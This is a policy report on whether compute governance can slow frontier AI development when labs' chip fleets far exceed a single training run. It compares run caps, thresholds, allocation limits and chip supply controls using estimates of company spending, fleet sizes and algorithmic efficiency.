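# Whether compute governance can slow frontier AI development when large laboratories own far more chips than one training run needs

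## What compute governance limits, and what a training run is

Compute governance means steering AI development through the computing power, or compute, that it runs on. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and governments can count and control chips more easily than ideas or software. Most of the rules written so far are based on the size of a single training run. A developer that uses more than a set number of operations to train a model takes on legal duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model for dangerous abilities. The rationale is that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so a very large run warrants scrutiny.

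Some people now want compute rules to help pace AI development. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced ("frontier") AI. A rule on training runs is one possible tool, but it is unclear what a rule on one run would restrain if a laboratory's chips could support many frontier runs at once. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated that OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million "H100-equivalents" (a unit explained below) at the end of 2025, and that one million of them could support dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

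### Operations, speed and chips

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run's compute is the total number of FLOP it uses, while a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare a training run's compute to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

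No chip works at its advertised peak for long, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job actually achieves. Put together:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, would perform roughly 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation. Twenty thousand chips would finish the same run in 45 days. A limit written in FLOP therefore lets a company choose how many chips to use and how soon to finish, whereas one written in FLOP/s applies to the machine regardless of how long it runs.

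Developers can also calculate the total number of operations from the model's design and the data it trained on. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes both this parameter-based method and the hardware-based one above. The two should roughly agree for the same run, so a regulator can treat a mismatch as a warning.

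Fleets contain many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The fleet figures cover the chips a developer uses, whether it owns or rents them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs.

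On these numbers, OpenAI's fleet was about 174 times the size of the cluster in the worked example. That ratio overstates how many frontier runs the fleet could support at once, because much of the capacity was busy serving customers and frontier runs now use more than the example's 10,000 chips. The whole fleet could hold seventeen runs of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, or three of half a million. The fleet estimate is also uncertain, with Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI running from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents.

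### From the first experiment to the paying customer

Work on a new model starts with small experiments. Researchers vary the architecture (the arrangement of the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters), the mix of data and the training method, and test the variants on models far smaller than the one they hope to build. Each trial uses little compute compared with the final run, but a laboratory runs a great many of them. Results at small scale give some guide to results at large scale because a model's performance on its training objective improves in a regular way as compute grows. These regular relationships are called scaling laws.

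The next stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts what follows in an enormous body of text, and the software adjusts the parameters after each batch to make the predictions a little better. A large block of chips works on this one job for weeks or months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes metrics to track how far AI companies automate their own research, notes that pretraining takes months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations. People usually mean pretraining when they speak of "a training run", and it is the part of development that outsiders have the best chance of noticing.

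A pretrained model needs further training before it is very useful. In fine-tuning, developers train it on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters towards whatever scored well. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also cited estimates that enhancements after pretraining can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so even in 2024 a small share of the compute could produce a large share of the capability.

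Those percentages are now old. A year later, after the arrival of "reasoning" models that spend extra compute working through a problem before they answer, Erben and colleagues reported that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened. Reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data (training material that other models produce) both consist largely of running a model over and over, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary use. From here on, "the final training run" includes these later stages but not the experiments that preceded it or the runs that the developer discarded.

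After testing a model, a company releases it and runs it for users. Running a finished model is called inference, and it takes very little compute per answer but a lot when there are a billion users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between serving its products and research and development, and that final training runs used less than half of the research and development share, judging by evidence from 2024. Companies also run models internally to write code, run experiments and generate data for later models. All these activities can use the same chips, so a company that can no longer use its chips for one purpose can often use them for another.

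### Why chips looked governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware. The paper, by nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, compares compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people). It identifies four properties of compute that the others lack or have in weaker form.

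Compute is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in a building that needs permits and a power connection. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse others access to it, whereas anyone who has downloaded a published algorithm can use it. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Very few firms make it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC still fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory. Ownership is also concentrated, with five American companies holding an estimated 70% or more of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

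All four are properties of hardware. They make it feasible to find out how many chips a company has, but they help much less in finding out what the chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that locating a data centre does not identify the models inside it, and that the operator would have to monitor and report its workloads to provide that information. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the American, European and British arrangements and found that none had an independent technical means of checking that reported training compute was accurate, or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. The early laws nonetheless used the training run as their unit of regulation, although the four properties help least with monitoring runs.

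Proponents of the 2024 argument acknowledged that improving algorithmic efficiency weakens it. Any given capability needs less compute each year, so chips that are too few to matter today may be enough later. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a companion essay by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, replied that this matters less at the frontier. As long as extra compute still improves capability, the most capable models will come from the few actors with the most chips, and governments can reach those actors. This is a good enough reason to watch the big laboratories, but it doesn't show that watching or limiting their largest runs would slow them down.

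### Five instruments

"Compute governance" covers rules that act on different quantities, and much confusion comes from treating them as one policy.

| Instrument | What it measures | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | FLOP spent on training one model | Triggers legal duties above the line; the run may go ahead |
| Run cap | FLOP spent on one training run | Forbids runs above the line |
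| Cluster registration | FLOP/s of one installation, sometimes with its network speed | Obliges the owner to report its existence, place and size |
| Allocation limit | Compute that a company devotes to advancing capabilities, over all its work | Sets a ceiling on that total |
| Control of chip supply | Chips made, sold or exported | Leaves some or all buyers with fewer chips |

Compute thresholds are meant to inform regulators and protect the public. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use them as an "initial filter" to select models for closer examination, and they advise against basing a developer's required safety measures on compute alone. Pistillo and colleagues agree. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold this way, set at 10²⁵ FLOP, which the small worked example above would exceed. The duties that thresholds trigger may add some weeks of testing, but they were not designed to slow development.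 They also don't extend beyond training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, found no threshold regime that attaches a duty to inference.

A run cap uses the same unit for the opposite purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and separate "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Strict thresholds are meant to stop or slow development, but they can do so only to the extent that progress depends on large individual runs.

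Registering clusters does not slow AI development by itself, but a government would need to know where the chips are before it could limit how companies use them. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, asked for reports on data-centre clusters with fast internal networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit speed used earlier). A government can use such a register to identify who could carry out a large run.

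Allocation limits directly target the pace of development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that companies spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. If the first figure were 100%, the rule would be a pause. The size of any one training run doesn't matter, because the limit covers all compute used to make models more capable, including experiments and internal inference. The drawback is that somebody has to check what the chips are used for, and the four properties don't help with that.

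Control of chip supply is the form of compute governance that governments have used longest to slow AI development deliberately, though mostly against rivals. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 to hold back Chinese technology, especially military technology. Controlling supply could in principle set the pace for all developers. Heim and colleagues suggest a public reserve of compute that governments would use to adjust how much is available to the economy. But a limit on total supply would take time to slow the leading laboratories, because they could keep growing for a while by renting a larger share of the existing chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

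### What counts as slowing

The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. This report uses a similar definition. A rule slows the frontier if a given capability arrives later than it would have without the rule, and the slowdown is the difference between the two dates.

A smaller training run does not necessarily slow frontier development. If a cap halves the size of a run and the laboratory uses the idle chips to find a method that needs half the compute, it may reach the same capabilities on the same date. A later release is not a slowdown either if the company already has the model and uses it internally. Any slowdown must also be measured against what would have happened without regulation, which nobody observes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic study of pacing rules, uses "full speed" for the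 path a laboratory follows with its usual allocation of compute and no regulation.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a compact way to see what a rule would have to change. In his model the speed of progress at a given capability level is

speed = research productivity × (*x* × *K*)^ε

where *K* is the company's installed compute, *x* is the share of it that goes to capability research, and ε says how strongly research responds to compute. Gan sets ε at one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed. Cutting *x* from 50% to 5% would then bring the speed down to a little under a third. But Gan also assumes that *K* doubles every six months, and at that rate the company would have its original quantity of research compute back after about 20 months. It would still be behind schedule, since an unregulated company would by then have ten times as much.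 These are illustrative numbers, which Gan does not present as estimates.

Improving methods also weaken any restriction on compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that holding progress back for more than a few months would probably require some limits on AI research as well as on hardware.

Gan's equation has no term for the size of the largest run, so a cap on single runs that left *x* and *K* unchanged would not change its result. An allocation limit lowers *x*, and control of chip supply lowers *K*. The model thus assumes that the size of the largest run has no effect of its own. This could be wrong, because some capabilities may appear only in models trained at very large scale, however many small experiments a laboratory performs. The case for using run caps to slow development depends on how far this is true.

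## Company accounts and chip counts: how small a share one training run takes

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for developing models, and roughly a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI derived these figures from press reports of OpenAI's accounts and its own estimates of each run's cost. If the figures are right and other laboratories are similar, a rule that affects only final runs would not restrict most of a laboratory's research compute. Companies rarely publish such a breakdown, so this conclusion depends heavily on Epoch AI's method.

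### OpenAI's books for 2024

The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI amortised the research cost, spreading it over several years in its accounts, so it had probably spent more than $1 billion on research compute that year. Epoch AI guessed that the cost was spread over two years, which would put the spending at $2 billion. It then combined research and training because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them.

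Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs. It counted the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate suggested a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. OpenAI probably ran it for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Sixty thousand chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $350 million. The other models, including GPT-4o and the first reasoning models, bring the total to around $480 million, or 9.6% of $5 billion.

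Several of these inputs could be wrong by a lot. If OpenAI amortised over four years, it spent $7 billion on developing models and the share drops to about 7%. If research cost only the $1 billion in the books, the share rises to 12%. The cost of the GPT-4.5 run affects the share more. With the chip count, duration and price all at the top of their ranges, that run alone cost nearly $1.2 billion, or 24% of the $5 billion. "A tenth" is therefore a rough estimate, but it is hard to find plausible inputs that bring the share for final runs close to half.

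### Two companies that had to disclose

MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their listing documents gave what they had spent on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set those sums against the cost of the companies' final runs. They already had estimates of the FLOP behind most of the models, and they turned FLOP into dollars like this:

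cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The bracketed term is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour, so dividing by it gives chip-hours. Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia's H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and links between chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilisation takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. The same run costs $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, and $5.6 million at 15% utilisation and $3 per chip-hour.

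Nobody outside the companies knows which of these is closest, so Denain and Wu ran a simulation with 50,000 draws. For each draw, they picked a utilisation and a price from the plausible range, picked a size for any run whose FLOP they didn't know, and recalculated the total. The spread of these totals gives the uncertainty. Within a draw, every model got the same price and the same utilisation for a given type of training, because they assumed these depend more on the market and the period than on the model. Separate draws for each model would have let high and low errors partly cancel, making the result look more certain than it was.

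| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is higher largely because of one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes the compute used to develop them. Z.ai's true share may be below 12.3% because its disclosure covers only compute bought from outside. The study's utilisation figure for reinforcement learning is 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make those runs more expensive and somewhat increase the Chinese companies' shares.

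Denain and Wu had a reason to expect final training runs to take a higher share at the Chinese companies. A follower can skip many experiments by reading the leaders' papers, training on the output of their models, or learning that something is possible. MiniMax fits this explanation (Anthropic accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude), but Z.ai doesn't. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that copying has not freed either company from the need to experiment. Three companies are too few to explain the differences between them, but final runs were the smaller part of spending at all three, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

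### What the percentages leave out

All of these are shares of spending. Denain and Wu warn that research tends to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because the company still pays for chips while experiments crash, sit in queues or need debugging. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's 9.6% of spending would be about 18% of the FLOP, and MiniMax's 22.6% would be about 37%. Spending is arguably the better measure for the question of pace, because it tracks how long a company holds the chips, and a chip-hour that a cap frees can go to other work regardless of how efficiently the previous job used it.

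A more serious gap is that the estimates count only the runs behind released models, whereas a run cap would apply to any large run, whether or not the company released the result. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s, in the largest run the company disclosed in 2025, and never released it. A study like Denain and Wu's would group that compute with the small experiments. A cap could therefore affect a larger share of research compute than these percentages suggest, and outsiders can't tell how much larger.

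Yearly shares also don't show how much of the fleet a run uses while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If the fleet grew steadily, OpenAI would have had around 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when GPT-4.5 was probably in training. A cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s was then between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips. A laboratory can therefore spend a tenth of its annual research budget on final runs and still have a third of its chips on one of them at some point in the year. By the end of 2025, however, the same cluster would have been only 2 to 6% of the fleet.

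### The prospectuses of 2026

The evidence so far is from 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for a stock-market listing planned for November. Its compute and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down Anthropic's compute spending. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, at most 27% of the total, and free access to Claude may have taken another $640 million. At least $5.93 billion, or about two thirds, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, those uses took at least $1.2 billion, or just over half. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, a Swedish report that draws on the Financial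 Times, also says about a quarter of the capacity goes to paying customers.

OpenAI has gone the other way, with inference rising from about a quarter of its compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, suspects that it may now take more than half. A company can evidently choose, within limits, how to split its compute between customers and research, and can change that split in a year. Anthropic chose research even though, as it told investors, customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. Chips freed from a training run would therefore not sit idle for lack of customers.

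Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not separate final training runs from experiments or internal inference, which is the split that matters most here. Using reports in The Information, Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or $6.8 billion together. The Wall Street Journal took a total of $7.3 billion from the draft prospectus, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Epoch's estimate was only 7% lower, which gives some reason to trust the OpenAI figures for 2024, since they rest on the same kind of reporting, although a total is easier to get right than a split.

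The May 2026 prospectus of SpaceX, which has taken over Elon Musk's laboratory xAI (now called SpaceXAI), is less helpful. In 2025, "infrastructure and cloud computing" costs in its AI business rose by $1.44 billion for research and development and by $412 million for serving users. These figures are increases, not totals, and the AI business includes the social network X. They are consistent with research taking most of the new compute, but SpaceX gives no figure for final training runs either.

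### Owned, rented and used

Company accounts show what share a training run takes, but a limit on allocation or a control on chip supply would have to apply to the chips themselves. Epoch AI has estimated how many H100-equivalents each of five leading developers had available at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (millions) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts |
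| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip stock and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | An OpenAI memo that put it at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip purchases and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements about its data centres in Memphis |

The OpenAI figure is among the better ones. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI converted it into chips by assuming that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. The mix matters because newer chips do more computation per watt. Including its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, while a GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs 2.1 kilowatts and does the work of two and a half H100s. As a check,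 Epoch AI divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by rental prices and got 1.64 million, which is close to the power-based figure. The same check for the end of 2024 came out a third higher than the power-based figure, so the agreement for 2025 may be partly luck. Epoch AI also sees a one-in-ten chance that the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other overheads, in which case the fleet was not much over a million.

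Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, roughly 16 million were running worldwide, so the five had a little under 40% of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also concludes that the share was probably below half. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements, generate images, run freely downloadable models, or do work for smaller AI companies.

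Chip ownership is a poor guide to chip use. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, but about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business, where Anthropic is a customer. DeepMind could be using between a third and two thirds of Google's running chips, an estimate that Epoch AI says involves a lot of guesswork. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but recommendation systems may have used half of Meta's. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceX's own laboratory had used until then. A register of chip owners would not have recorded this transfer from one frontier developer to another.

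The definition of "used" is also imprecise. Epoch AI counts the chips a developer could use on a given day, including idle ones. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't pay for and can't move to research. Epoch AI excludes these chips, which might add up to 25% to OpenAI's total. Anthropic does pay for the corresponding chips at its cloud partners, so Epoch AI includes them. A rule requiring companies to devote 70% of their compute to outside customers would have to specify which company's total includes such chips, since that could determine whether a company near the threshold complies.

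Renting chips can also commit a company to years of payments. By Tom's Hardware's count, Anthropic has signed contracts worth roughly $800 billion. It owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion over the coming years whether or not it uses the capacity, but it can leave its SpaceX contract from early 2027 on 90 days' notice. Anthropic has also begun buying its own chips and placing them in rented data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. If a rule blocks one very large training run, a company that must pay for its chips anyway has a strong reason to use them for something else.

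### A whole fleet on one run

A simple calculation shows how far fleets have outgrown runs. Take OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, rounded down to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That unit rests on 8-bit speed, but developers have done much of their training in 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is half as fast. (Denain and Wu assumed 16-bit unless a developer stated otherwise, and only one model in their sample was an exception.) At 30% utilisation, with 86,400 seconds in a day, the fleet would perform

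1.7 million × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 86,400 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day

Each day, the fleet could perform more than four times the amount of computation set as the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 2.3 days. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about eleven and a half days. Because the size of the fleet is uncertain, a run that large could take anywhere from nine to sixteen days, and training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve the time.

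No company could do this in practice. About half of OpenAI's compute was serving around a billion users, and diverting it would have disrupted their service. The chips are also spread across many sites. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others, and chips in different cities can't exchange data nearly as fast as chips in one building. Even Anthropic, for which Amazon built an unusually large campus in Indiana, had only about 40% of its chips there.

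The chips also differ in age and make. In most large runs, all the chips must finish a step before any of them starts the next, so an old chip slows the new ones unless engineers give it less to do. Anthropic's fleet mixes chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which need different software. Chips also fail, and if each one did so on average once in five years, a run on a million chips would lose one about every two and a half minutes. Each time, the run would have to recover from a saved copy or carry on without the failed chip.

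A more realistic plan would give one run a fifth of the fleet. At the same utilisation, 340,000 H100-equivalents would finish 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 57 days, while the other four fifths remained available for experiments and serving customers. The run would use about 3% of the fleet's computing capacity for the year, or 6% of the half that goes to research.

Suppose a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per training run forces the laboratory to cut this run to the limit. The cap frees 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about nine days of the fleet's work. This is a tiny restriction on total compute, and the laboratory may use the freed compute for experiments, so the cap slows progress only if experiments can't replace the large run.

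### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

The gap between the size of chip fleets and the size of training runs opened partly because OpenAI found a way to improve its models with less compute. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks but very likely took less compute to train. Every earlier GPT had taken more than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) traces the change to reasoning models. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they learned to scale up reinforcement learning, and tripling post-training compute improved models at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

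In a round-number example from Epoch AI, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. The new methods could give equal performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of further training. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Scaling up reinforcement learning requires many trials, which use more compute on a larger model, and suitable tasks, which take people months to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI pushed the later training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

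GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but developing it probably took more compute in total. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025 (Epoch AI's later estimate is about $8 billion). This one case shows that a laboratory can advance the frontier with a smaller final run when its methods improve. A cap set just below the size of GPT-4.5's final run would not have stopped GPT-5. GPT-5 may still have depended on large runs, because a developer can use a bigger model to generate training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the bigger model's compute should then count towards the smaller one's total.

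Whether the gap between fleets and single training runs is still growing depends on which runs one counts. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while OpenAI's fleet grew about seventeenfold in two years. For the best models, then, the gap widened a great deal. But the largest runs, which did not always produce the best models, grew about fivefold a year, roughly as fast as the fleets.

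Epoch AI expected the pause in the growth of OpenAI's runs to be short. By one estimate, developers were increasing compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, from a very small base. At that rate, reinforcement learning would soon use about as much compute as pretraining, and each further increase would then take about as much compute as enlarging the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good data or training tasks prevented it.

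Even so, a final run has to grow about fourfold a year to keep its share of a fleet like OpenAI's, and the companies have the money for larger fleets. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If OpenAI's fleet triples to about 5 million H100-equivalents, the hypothetical eleven-day run would take less than four days.

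Growth this fast can't go on indefinitely, because the leading laboratories are expanding faster than the world's supply of chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world AI compute and quadruple their fleets every year while the world total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, their fleets could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Until then, a limit on total supply would leave the two laboratories some room to expand by outbidding other users.

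Outsiders know much less about the training runs behind 2026 models than about the chip fleets companies use. Epoch AI has only limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. Reinforcement learning may have greatly increased the compute used in final runs, which would raise their share. Equally, companies may have put most of their new chips into experiments and into running models for their own researchers, in which case the share has fallen below a tenth. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough bound. A final run that took half of the company's compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would have cost nearly $3 billion, about six times Epoch AI's estimate of what Grok 4 cost to train.

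## Studies of research compute: what a cap on single runs would slow

A cap on single runs would leave a laboratory most of its research compute, but the laboratory could no longer improve its models by training each one with more operations than the last. How much this would slow development depends on how much past progress came from larger runs and on whether methods would keep improving as fast once runs stopped growing.

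### Effective compute

Researchers often combine the two sources of progress in one quantity:

effective compute = operations × algorithmic efficiency

If this year's methods need a third as many operations as last year's to reach a given capability, efficiency has tripled. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP can then match a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that uses last year's methods.

Suppose the largest run grows fivefold each year and efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and freezing the size of runs cuts this to threefold. Each multiplication of effective compute by the same factor has tended to add about the same amount of capability, so the two rates should be compared by their logarithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe this relationship as close to log-linear across many orders of magnitude. Log 3 divided by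 log 15 is 0.41, so progress would continue at about 41% of its former pace, and a year's worth of progress would take about two and a half years.

Estimates of the efficiency gain vary widely, and the result varies with them:

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth of effective compute if runs grow 5× | Pace with run size frozen | Time needed for a year's former progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 7.5× | 20% | 5.0 years |
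| 3× | 15× | 41% | 2.5 years |
| 10× | 50× | 59% | 1.7 years |
| 60× | 300× | 72% | 1.4 years |

The result depends just as much on how fast training runs grow. For some years after GPT-4, the best models' runs grew much more slowly than fivefold a year. If runs grew only 1.5-fold a year and efficiency tenfold, effective compute would also grow 15-fold a year, but freezing the size of runs would leave 85% of the pace.

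A cap below the size of today's largest runs also causes an immediate loss. Cutting a run from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP divides its effective compute by fifty. A laboratory whose efficiency triples every year makes up the loss in about three and a half years, and one whose efficiency grows tenfold every year does so in about twenty months. To hold capability at a fixed level, a government would have to keep lowering the cap. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the cap would have to fall to about 10²⁴ after four years if efficiency tripled annually, or to 10²² if it grew tenfold. *The Closing Window* argues that if efficiency gains eventually let a single consumer chip train a dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

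### How fast efficiency improves

The usual figure of 3× a year comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of published language models in 2024. Ho has since reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Some researchers choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line. Others fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and release date. Both approaches are limited because outsiders know the training compute of too few models. Ho also acknowledges that his 2024 paper assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which could have overstated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

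Ho's own best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. With runs growing fivefold a year, that interval implies that progress under a freeze would continue at 30% to 71% of its pace without one.

Efficiency can also be estimated from prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year for frontier models. When the paper counts only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the falling price of hardware, it finds an efficiency gain of about 3× a year. This estimate is for running models, and training efficiency may improve at a different rate.

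The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have drawn up plans for an international halt to AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line for each of many capability levels and averages the slopes using subjective weights. A comment under its forum copy gives slopes for three of those levels that correspond to 16× to 26× a year.

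The high estimates measure catch-up, or how quickly followers can match a capability that already exists. If a cap applied to every laboratory, none would have a larger model to learn from, so these estimates probably overstate how fast the frontier would advance under a cap. They do suggest that a cap on the leaders alone would not keep the rest of the industry from catching up.

Ho also doubts that new algorithms account for all the measured gain. At 10× a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a millionfold improvement, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. He thinks much of the gain came from better data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. A cap on runs would not directly restrict work on data.

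### Most innovations started small

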